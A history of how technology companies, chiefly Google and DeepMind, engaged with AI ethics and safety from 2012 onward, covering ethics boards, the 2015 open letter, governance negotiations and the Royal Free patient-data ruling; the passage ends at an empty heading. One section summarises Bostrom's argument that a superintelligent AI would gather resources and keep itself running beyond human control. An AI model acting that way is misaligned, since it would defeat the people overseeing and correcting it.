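# Technology companies' engagement with AI ethics and safety in the mid-2010s

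## Why technology companies began to talk about AI risk, 2012 to 2015

In the mid-2010s, Google, its London subsidiary DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook, Amazon and Apple publicly promised to study the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, or to let outsiders study them. AI is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as recognising speech, classifying images and making decisions. No law required these promises. Most date from 2014 to 2017, when AI had just become very valuable to the companies and a few famous people had begun to warn in public that it might be dangerous.

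### Deep learning and the race for researchers

The commercial change began in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a program that recognised what was in a photograph. AlexNet was a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. A computer adjusts the connections over many examples until the network gives the right answers. Researchers call the use of networks with many layers deep learning. The idea went back to the 1950s, and according to Technology Times most people in the field considered it a dead end until the Toronto group proved otherwise. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, credits AlexNet with starting the approach that still prevails in AI.

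Companies reacted within months. Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to the work. On a lawyer's advice, Hinton instead founded a company, DNNresearch, with the two students, and in December 2012 he auctioned it by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then an independent two-year-old start-up. Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to Inside Angle, or nearly $15 million for each of the company's three members. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, dates the industry's contest over AI to this sale.

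Facebook then hired Yann LeCun to run its AI laboratory, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng to lead its research. Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in a deal that included the promise of an ethics board. The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* describes the internet giants as fighting over academics whose ideas companies like Microsoft had used for years without much public notice. An article in The Economist, *Million-dollar babies* (2016), put the technology giants' spending on AI deals at $8.5 billion in 2015, four times the figure for 2010. By then companies were using the new methods in speech recognition, machine translation and image classification, where a small gain in accuracy could be worth a lot of money. The hiring also meant that many of the scientists best able to judge the risks of AI now worked for companies that sold it.

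### AI ethics and AI safety

Two fields of study address those risks, and public discussion often treated them as one. AI ethics is the study of harms and duties in the use of AI, such as bias, privacy, job loss and accountability. AI safety is work to prevent unintended harm by AI systems, from everyday accidents to the loss of human control over very capable systems.

In *Reflections and Framing*, Eric Horvitz (2014), a senior scientist at Microsoft, listed ethics and safety as separate topics for study. Under ethics, Horvitz asked whether a system that sounds like a person on the telephone should have to disclose that it is a machine. Under safety, Horvitz asked whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act, and turn to a person for help. Some cases belong to both fields. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, engineers need to find out why it failed to stop, and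 a court needs to decide who is liable.

The distinction between AI ethics and AI safety matters because companies often worked on one and were then judged on the other. Research on biased data did not address the risk of losing control of AI systems, and a company with a respected safety team could still mishandle personal records.

Much of the argument over safety concerned systems that did not exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was the declared goal of DeepMind and later of OpenAI, the nonprofit laboratory that Elon Musk and others founded in December 2015. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly all fields. Experts disagreed widely about how soon either might arrive. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that staff of the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker,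 thought it plausible that machines would match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks "sometime this century". Many researchers thought the question too remote to be worth their time.

### The warnings of 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought the long-term risk from AI to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would determine their future, as people now determine the future of gorillas. The machine would not have to be hostile, because almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and keep itself running, and nobody knew how to specify a goal that would be safe for people if a machine pursued it thoroughly. Bostrom concluded that people had to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one, since they might not get a second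 attempt.

On 2 August 2014 Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking said that year that superhuman AI could bring incalculable benefits and could also end the human race. Metz (2018) judged in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that the book had an outsized effect on the discussion, one that "some would argue" was fear-mongering. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was among those who thought Musk was an alarmist.

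None of the three was an AI researcher, and the companies could easily have ignored a philosopher and a physicist. Musk was harder to ignore because few people who had warned about AI before him had comparable standing in the technology industry, as Metz notes, or had put as much of their own money into the issue.

### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz had come to the subject earlier and more calmly. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, Horvitz commissioned a panel in 2008 on the long-term future of AI. Its three groups looked at near-term concerns, speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics. The participants met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. They were optimistic overall but left more questions than a single panel could address. Early in 2014 Horvitz proposed a programme to Stanford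 University that would revisit those questions every few years for at least a century. Stanford accepted that June, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, began in December.

*Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (domain-b, 2015), which reproduces the university's announcement, describes the study as a "private philanthropic initiative" funded by a gift from Eric and Mary Horvitz. Microsoft did not set it up. The gift was an endowment meant to last "for as long as Stanford exists", according to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016). The first standing committee consisted of Horvitz, the Stanford professor Russ Altman and five other academics. About every five years, the committee recruits a new panel of experts to write a report.

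Loss of control was one of 18 topics in the founding memo, and Horvitz handled it cautiously. Like Bostrom's readers, he asked whether superintelligent machines might one day act against human wishes, and what research would make that less likely. But he also expected that the harm from delays in using good AI, in hospitals for instance, would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised, and he suggested that research might calm fears by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. A technology company could accept this position much more easily than Musk's.

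The committee had expected to take several years over the first report, but according to Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, within months AI was entering daily life too fast for that. A panel of 17, some of them from corporate laboratories, published the report in September 2016. It covered life in North American cities up to 2030 and left out military uses. The panel wanted AI systems to be open enough for academics, government experts and journalists to test them for fairness, security and privacy. It also warned that poorly informed regulation "that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake". Barbara Grosz, who had chaired the committee, and Peter Stone, who had chaired the panel, still described general-purpose AI as science fiction in 2018.

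That judgement has not held up. The study's third report came out in 2026, and *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the report's main findings that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The panel also found that the public has had little say in how AI is developed. AI100 has kept to its timetable, but it has only produced reports, and no company ever had to act on them.

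### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

In early January 2015, AI researchers from universities and companies met privately in Puerto Rico with economists, lawyers and specialists in catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston group founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale dangers from new technology, organised the meeting with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. According to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, the meeting was funded by Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and both organisations. The participants left with a set of research priorities, and about a week later the institute published an open letter supporting those priorities.

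The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a four-paragraph letter calling for more research on keeping AI reliable and useful to society as it grows more capable. The signatories first described twenty years of progress in building systems that perceive and act. They then described the money this progress was attracting and its possible benefits, including the end of disease and poverty, and said that research should help society gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The third paragraph contains the call for research and says that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". The last paragraph adds that this research could start at once. The letter does not mention superintelligence or regulation, and it makes no request of companies.

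The detail was in a twelve-page research agenda by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. It covered AI ethics as well as AI safety. Among the nearer questions were the effect of AI on jobs, privacy under mass analysis of data, who should answer for the mistakes of autonomous weapons, and how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of a major accident against a large chance of a minor one. The authors sorted the technical work into four problems:

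- **Verification:** whether engineers built the system right, so that it meets its specification.
- **Validity:** whether they built the right system, since one that meets its specification may still behave badly.
- **Security:** whether outsiders can tamper with it.
- **Control:** whether people can still correct a system after finding out that they built it wrong.

At the end, Russell and his co-authors quoted Horvitz's questions about losing control of superintelligent machines. They added that existing methods, such as training a system by trial and error to maximise a simple score, would not be enough to prevent a loss of control. The letter itself did not include this discussion.

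CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatures on 11 January. When AI Magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in its winter issue there were nearly 7,000, and the total later passed 11,000. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes these people from the large technology companies:

| Company | Signatories |
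|---|---|
| Google | Peter Norvig, director of research; Geoffrey Hinton; Ilya Sutskever; Blaise Agüera y Arcas; Vincent Vanhoucke |
| DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders; four researchers |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz, research director; Christopher Bishop, distinguished scientist |
| Facebook | Yann LeCun, head of the AI laboratory |
| IBM | Guruduth Banavar, vice president; Grady Booch, IBM Fellow |
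| Nvidia | Jen-Hsun Huang, chief executive |
| Apple | Steve Wozniak, co-founder |
| Amazon | None |

Everyone who signed the letter did so as an individual, with their employer's name listed for identification. The press blurred this distinction almost at once. No company had signed the letter, but CIO headlined its report *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*.

The letter showed that senior researchers at five of the biggest companies were willing to publicly call work on safe and beneficial AI "important and timely." A year earlier, the subject had belonged mostly to philosophers and a few small institutes. Signing did not mean that a researcher shared Bostrom's fears. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the institute, had looked for wording that people on both sides of that argument could accept. LeCun signed two months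 after a dinner at which he and other Facebook staff had tried to talk Musk out of his views.

### Musk's donation and the first grants

On 15 January, days after the letter came out, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. He cited the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Most of the money was for technical work, with the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. About 300 teams applied, and *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) puts their requests at about $100 million in total.

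On 1 July the institute chose 37 projects and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. The Open Philanthropy Project supplied $1,186,000 of this. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) explains that the institute held back $4 million of Musk's $10 million for a later round, although Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* attributes the full $10 million to the 37 projects. The largest publicised award was $1.5 million for a policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Three teams worked on systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, studied how a learning system might recognise a situation its designers never anticipated. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control".

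The results were mixed. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Its staff thought the programme had made safety research look more legitimate to academics, but they had grown more worried about applicants describing work they already planned to do as safety research. They were also surprised that many of the budgets were only around $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the reviewers. Four of the funded projects would probably have been rejected in the first round without his support.

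No technology company contributed to the $7 million, which was less than a thousandth of what the technology giants spent on AI deals in 2015 alone. Companies now help to pay for this kind of research. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic are among the backers of a programme at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which has announced 60 grants and total support of £27 million. In 2015, although researchers had signed and Musk had paid, the researchers' employers had promised very little. Over the next two years Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and the backers of OpenAI made commitments in the form of ethics boards, outside reviewers, a donor-funded laboratory, an industry body, research programmes and published principles.

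## The ethics board Google promised when it bought DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a year before the open letter, it agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of the sale. This was Google's first commitment of this kind. An ethics board reviews how a company develops or uses AI, and it may have the power to veto decisions or only to give advice. DeepMind's founders wanted theirs to have real power and spent years negotiating with Google over how to arrange this. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to any of the founders' plans.

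### The terms of the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's March 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. He did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched out a plan to pay for its research by designing games. But Google had far more money and computing power than DeepMind could get alone, and Hassabis hoped to use both without losing control of the company.

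Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor who paid for the Puerto Rico conference a year later, told The Guardian that, to the best of his knowledge, Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms". He had not taken part in the negotiations. DeepMind accepted the offer partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee the company's future work. If Tallinn was right, the founders gave up money to get the board, so they probably took it seriously.

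DeepMind also wanted Google to rule out weapons and surveillance. According to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis got Google to pledge never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. A ban like this is simpler than a board because it settles in advance whether such uses are allowed, but someone still has to decide what counts as a military purpose and be able to object if the owner changes its mind.

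Google did not confirm the board when it announced the purchase. The public learned of it from a leak to the technology news site The Information, which published Efrati's (2014) *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* on 26 January. Reporters were unsure what the condition meant, and Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* answered "No idea" when it raised the question.

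Ten days after the leak, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board. Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December, and one of them, Boston Dynamics, had contracts with the American military. Lin and Selinger wrote that the board might be a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction. They also allowed that the talk of robot armies might be gossip prompted by a lack of information, and that Google might only want a better search engine.

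### Three years of questions

Senior people at DeepMind confirmed that the ethics board existed and cited it as proof that the company took ethics seriously, but they would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or, for a long time, whether it had met. The Guardian asked Google and DeepMind about the board repeatedly over three years and got one answer on the record.

In January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He called it an internal board that discussed confidential matters, and said that so far it had mainly served to educate its own members about the issues. He added that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet, but that DeepMind might say more in future.

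When the newspaper asked a year later whether DeepMind stood by this, a spokesperson said it was crucial to include independent experts "from outside the field of AI" who had experience of ethical questions in other sciences, and that they needed a lot of time to learn the state of the art. That could explain why the board had made no decisions, but not why its members' names were secret. Lucid.AI, a small company in Texas, had by then published the names of its six-person ethics board, which included an official from Unicef and a professor at Imperial College London. DeepMind was open about a second panel, which reviewed its work with British hospitals.

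Two people who cared about the long-term risk defended the board. Tallinn called such boards "a partial solution to navigating a potentially hazardous moral landscape". He argued that selling control of powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to lead to a good world, and gave an arms race in autonomous weapons as an example of what could go wrong. Nick Bostrom thought that a company hoping to "solve intelligence" ought to have a process for thinking about what success would mean. Because the board dealt with long-term issues, he thought setting it up well mattered more than setting it up quickly. He could not think of another case in which a small group selling itself to a large company had created a mechanism to make the buyer use its inventions ethically and safely.

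Bostrom's argument is a good defence of the board's slowness but does little to justify its secrecy. A board can publish its members and powers even if it takes years to make its first decision. Without that information, nobody outside the company could tell whether the mechanism he praised was working.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The fullest account of the board's activities is *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind by Mallaby (2026), which identifies only one meeting, in August 2015 at Musk's company SpaceX. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The book is therefore a strong source for what DeepMind's leaders wanted, but a less certain one for Google's reasons.

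The choice of venue shows that the founders wanted outsiders who would take the job seriously. Musk seemed to be one, since he had money, technical knowledge and a well-known fear of AI. But by December he had helped to found OpenAI, a direct rival. The board was supposed to hear confidential information about DeepMind's progress towards AGI, which it could hardly do in front of a competitor. No second meeting has been reported.

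The problem was a general one for outside oversight of AGI and did not come only from one bad choice of member. In 2015 few people outside the companies both understood the technology and believed that it mattered, and those who did were likely to want a laboratory of their own. This may be why DeepMind later wanted experts from outside the field. They would have had no competing interest, but would have depended on DeepMind to explain the technology they were judging.

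Mallaby's date also changes how Hassabis's January 2016 answer reads. DeepMind had indeed convened the board, but Hassabis said it was "progressing very well" five months after its only known meeting and about a month after Musk and others had announced OpenAI.

### A contract over AGI

Hodson described the board very differently in 2019. A person familiar with the sale told him that, in the year before it, Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. This would prevent Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. The source said the arrangement had solid legal backing and was not a cosmetic concession. A second source, close to both companies, said that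 all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the contract and said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

Hodson's account of the board's legal control over AGI and Mallaby's account of its single meeting can both be true, because the contract could remain in force without the members meeting. It covered a technology that did not exist in 2019, so the board could hold its rights for years without using them. If the three founders were still members, the board also still formally existed after the outsiders had left.

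The contract covered core AGI technology, so it gave the board no evident say over other products DeepMind was building for Google, such as software for cooling data centres. Someone would have had to decide when a system had become AGI, and Google would have had a strong incentive to say that none had yet. As DeepMind's only shareholder and the funder of its research, Google could also put pressure on the company in many ways that didn't involve its intellectual property.

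The best evidence that the founders found the contract inadequate is that Hassabis and his colleagues were in a long negotiation for something stronger while Hodson's sources were describing the contract as a firm protection. The sources may also have overstated how strong it was. Hodson relied on one person for the central claim, and people close to DeepMind had an interest in making the company look independent during those talks.

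DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, had places on the board. If they had controlled it, they would have protected DeepMind from Google, but outside members could not have protected the public from the laboratory because the founders would have had enough votes to ignore them.

### Project Mario

The negotiation, called Project Mario, aimed to spin DeepMind out as a separate company with its own board. This no longer seemed far-fetched because Google had reorganised itself in 2015 as a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet.

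Mallaby reports one design for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. The two sides got as far as term sheets, short documents that set out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract. Of all the plans, this one gave outsiders the clearest role. If the board decided by simple majority, a proposal would need five votes, so in any dispute between Alphabet and DeepMind the winner would need at least two of the three independents.

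The independents could have settled a dispute between DeepMind and Alphabet, but they could not have protected the public from a plan that both supported, because the two would together have had six votes. Much would also have depended on who could appoint and dismiss the independents.

Another plan went further and would have made DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that charities and clubs often use. Such a company has no shares. It has members instead of shareholders, and they promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails and usually elect its directors. Google could have been a member or signed contracts with the company, but it could not have owned it as it owned DeepMind, and nobody could have bought it. If the company's constitution gave it a public purpose, its directors would have had to serve that purpose and not Alphabet's investors. Outsiders could then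 have had power as members or directors, if the founders' rules allowed it.

The planned company would have no shares to sell, so it needed another source of funds. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, offered $1 billion, which was a hundred times what Musk gave to the Future of Life Institute but small compared with DeepMind's costs. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, and lost £282 million. At that rate Hoffman's money would have lasted between two and three years. At the 2019 rate, when the loss reached £477 million (about $660 million), it would have lasted a year and a half. DeepMind would also have had to buy or negotiate for the computing power it got from Google.

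Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015 and Alphabet's in 2019, objected to the plans. His position was strong because Google already owned DeepMind, and only Google could release it. In 2013, when Facebook was also bidding, Hassabis could have taken his company elsewhere. After the sale, the founders could only threaten to quit, and they would have had to leave the technology behind.

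### Google's external advisory council

While these private talks continued, Google publicly announced an ethics board on 26 March 2019, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), with eight members from outside the company. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports that the council was to meet four times that year and consider matters such as the use of AI by authoritarian states, algorithms that produce different outcomes for different groups, and whether Google should take on military work.

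The council had independent members but little power. Android Authority's *That week-old Google AI ethics council?* (2019) describes its job as monitoring the ethical effects of new technology and informing Google and other companies of any concerns. It had no veto, and Google could have ignored all of its advice.

Opposition from Google's own employees led to the council's closure. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Employees published an open letter demanding her removal over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views. The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board* counts nearly 2,500 signatures. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. On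 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google closed it, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019) notes that the council's first meeting was due that month.

The employees objected to one person and to Google's judgement in choosing her, and there was little discussion of what powers the council should have. They could object because Google had published the members' names. DeepMind's board was secret, so it never faced such a protest, and nobody outside could notice when it stopped meeting. Google said it was "going back to the drawing board". A company watching this could easily conclude that an internal committee was safer.

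### The end of the talks

Google broke off negotiations with DeepMind in April 2021, ending the founders' bid for independence. Parmy Olson reported the news in The Wall Street Journal the next month. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) summarises her findings, which agree with Mallaby's on the main point. The founders had asked for a nonprofit's legal structure because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind.

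Google's reply is hard to fault commercially, because the company had covered DeepMind's losses for seven years and regarded AI as its future. But Google knew that DeepMind was pursuing AGI when it agreed to the ethics board in 2014. That work needed a great deal of money, and each year of funding gave Google a better reason to refuse the independence that the founders wanted for AGI.

Olson also reported that a different body, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), would oversee DeepMind's work from then on. The ATRC was the company's highest review board and consisted mostly of senior Google executives. Nobody said what had happened to the 2014 board. DeepMind told The Verge that it had discussed various structures over the years and had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

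| Arrangement | Places for outsiders | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety board promised in 2014 | Some, never officially named | Unclear; in 2016 the members were still learning the issues |
| Review Agreement | Depended on who sat on the ethics board | Share control of AGI once it existed |
| Nine-member board | Three of nine | Decide disputes between DeepMind and Alphabet |
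| Company limited by guarantee | Open to negotiation | Hold power as members or directors, with no owner above them |
| External advisory council (ATEAC), 2019 | All eight | Advise |
| Review council (ATRC), from 2021 | Few or none | Little or nothing |

### Hassabis's case for trust

After years of work on term sheets, Hassabis told Mallaby he had concluded that personal trust works better than governance structures. On this view, it matters more to have responsible people present and on good terms with the decision-makers than to have a board with the right number of seats.

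DeepMind had a lot of freedom under Google, mostly because of personal relationships. Hodson judged in 2019 that Google had not interfered much so far, partly because Larry Page, the co-founder who then ran Alphabet, sympathised with the search for AGI. Another reason was that many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, which would rather have them in London than lose them to Facebook or Apple. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI group, in 2023, it put Hassabis in charge of the combined group, which gave him more influence over Google's AI than an ethics board could have.

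The comparison is unfair, however, because Hassabis had seen trust in practice but had no working structure to compare it with. The 2014 board barely operated, and Google never accepted the stronger designs. Trust had already failed in places, too. In November 2018, for example, Google took over DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

The pledge on military use is a better test, because it was specific and Hassabis had asked for it. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its published AI principles. Hassabis defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying "We're the same people who we were yesterday" and that the benefits of any such use would have to substantially outweigh the risks. His defence depends on the public trusting the people at Google now that the rule is gone.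 That April, TIME wrote that the pledge Hassabis had obtained in 2014 "is no more", and that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel.

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google went further a year later, in April 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, spent months arguing against the deal inside the company and tried to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose it. He resigned in June. Staff in London had begun campaigning for a union in May, partly to regain some influence over such decisions.

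Good relations with the people at the top did not help Turner or the 580. The nine-member board might have made a difference. If the board had voted on the deal, Alphabet would have needed support from at least two members besides its own three. It might well have found them, because OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others signed similar contracts, but it would have had to make its case to people it did not employ. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, recalls that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen, and calls the outcome "a cautionary tale".

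### From chief executive to chairman

On 5 August 2026, five months after Mallaby's book came out, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) presented the move to staff as a promotion to larger questions. Pichai wrote that Hassabis could now focus fully on "actively shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was close and that he wanted time to help influence what came next.

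Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind for 13 years, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president of Google and reports to Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu oversees the Gemini models and frontier research. In their messages, Pichai and Hassabis both described the chair's role in that work as advisory, and neither mentioned any decision that the chair can make or block.

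Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and somewhat reduced the laboratory's independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis's role had expanded, that he and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. Google also had commercial reasons for a change, since it had missed several release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model and had lost well-known researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic.

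Whichever side is right about the motive, the move exposes the weakness in Hassabis's verdict, which is that trust depends on particular people staying in their jobs, whereas the powers of a board seat pass to whoever holds it next. Page had stopped running Alphabet in 2019, and now Hassabis no longer ran DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu may share all of Hassabis's concerns about AGI, but he inherited no board, veto or independent company with which to act on them if Pichai disagrees.

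Hassabis does not seem to think that trust is enough for the industry as a whole. In 2026 he called for a standards body within the American government to govern the companies that build the most advanced models. He based the proposal on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers in the United States. Such a body could set rules for Google from outside, a power that no ethics board at DeepMind ever had.

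## Outside reviewers at DeepMind Health and the DeepMind ethics unit

DeepMind never named the members of its main ethics board, but it let nine outsiders examine its work in British hospitals and publish whatever they found. It announced this panel in February 2016 along with DeepMind Health, the division it would review. Three months earlier, a London hospital group had given DeepMind the identifiable medical records of about 1.6 million people. The reviewers therefore spent much of their first year on the decision by DeepMind and the hospitals to share those records.

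### The Royal Free agreement

In July 2015, doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, one of the largest providers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), asked DeepMind for help with acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage with few early symptoms. A blood test can reveal it, but busy doctors might not see the result for hours or even days. DeepMind built Streams, a phone app that alerted a doctor or nurse when a result suggested an injury. Streams relied on a formula that the NHS had published in 2014, not on AI. DeepMind's contribution was to get the alert and the patient's history to the right person quickly.

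*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) compared what DeepMind told the public with the agreement behind the project. Julia Powles was a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson is the journalist who later reported on DeepMind's contract over AGI. The trust had signed the eight-page agreement with Google's British company on 29 September 2015. It let DeepMind build tools "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", not only for kidneys, and it did not rule out using AI on the data. It also had no terms for keeping the records separate from the personal data Google already held.

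The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer at the trust's hospitals over more than five years. They included treatments unrelated to kidney disease, such as the setting of broken bones. DeepMind mentioned none of this when it announced Streams. New Scientist revealed how much data the company held in an investigation published on 29 April 2016.

The legal dispute was about whether DeepMind was providing direct care, the term in British rules for helping to treat an individual patient. A hospital can share a patient's records with someone who provides direct care because the patient's consent is implied. Anyone else needs the patient's explicit consent or another legal basis, such as approval for research. DeepMind had neither, so it and the trust argued that Streams provided direct care to every patient in the data.

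Powles and Hodson thought this argument failed for most of those patients. The trust said acute kidney injury affects about one in six inpatients. An app that monitors for the condition has to check some people who turn out not to have it, so more than one in six might count as receiving direct care. But the data also covered people who had never had the blood test, people who had left hospital years before, and people who had died. DeepMind could hardly claim to be preventing or treating kidney injury in them.

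DeepMind's staff and advisers answered the article with 47 points of disagreement. They complained of factual errors and pointed out that DeepMind and the trust had already replaced the 2015 agreement. The new contract, signed in November 2016, was much tighter, which suggests that the critics were right about the old one.

### The Information Commissioner's ruling

On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, ruled that the Royal Free had broken that law by giving the records to DeepMind. The ruling concerned DeepMind's use of real patients' records to check that the Streams app was safe before doctors relied on it. The ICO was not satisfied that this use had a legal basis. In the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said that patients "would not have reasonably expected" their information to be used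 in this way.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) lists at least four breaches. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the trust could not show that testing one app required 1.6 million records. Patients who did not know about the transfer could not use their legal right to object to it.

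The ICO could impose fines of up to £500,000, but it only asked the trust to sign an undertaking. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the privacy risks and commission an outside audit. The law firm Linklaters did the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at the time was lawful, though it asked for some improvements.

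The ICO ruled against the trust alone because it treated the Royal Free as the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and DeepMind as a data processor, which follows the controller's instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind might be a joint controller, and they later objected that the ICO had accepted the company's description of itself without giving evidence for it. The National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health records, also thought the 2015 contract read partly like an agreement between two controllers. The contract's broad purposes support that view, since a company that only follows instructions has little need for permission to build tools for every part of the body.

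DeepMind accepted more blame than the ruling required. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." They admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its data rules, and had built Streams for doctors and nurses without thinking enough about patients. They also wrote that DeepMind had invited outside reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". DeepMind had announced the reviewers only about two months before the New Scientist report, and they did not meet until June 2016.

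### Nine reviewers without a secrecy agreement

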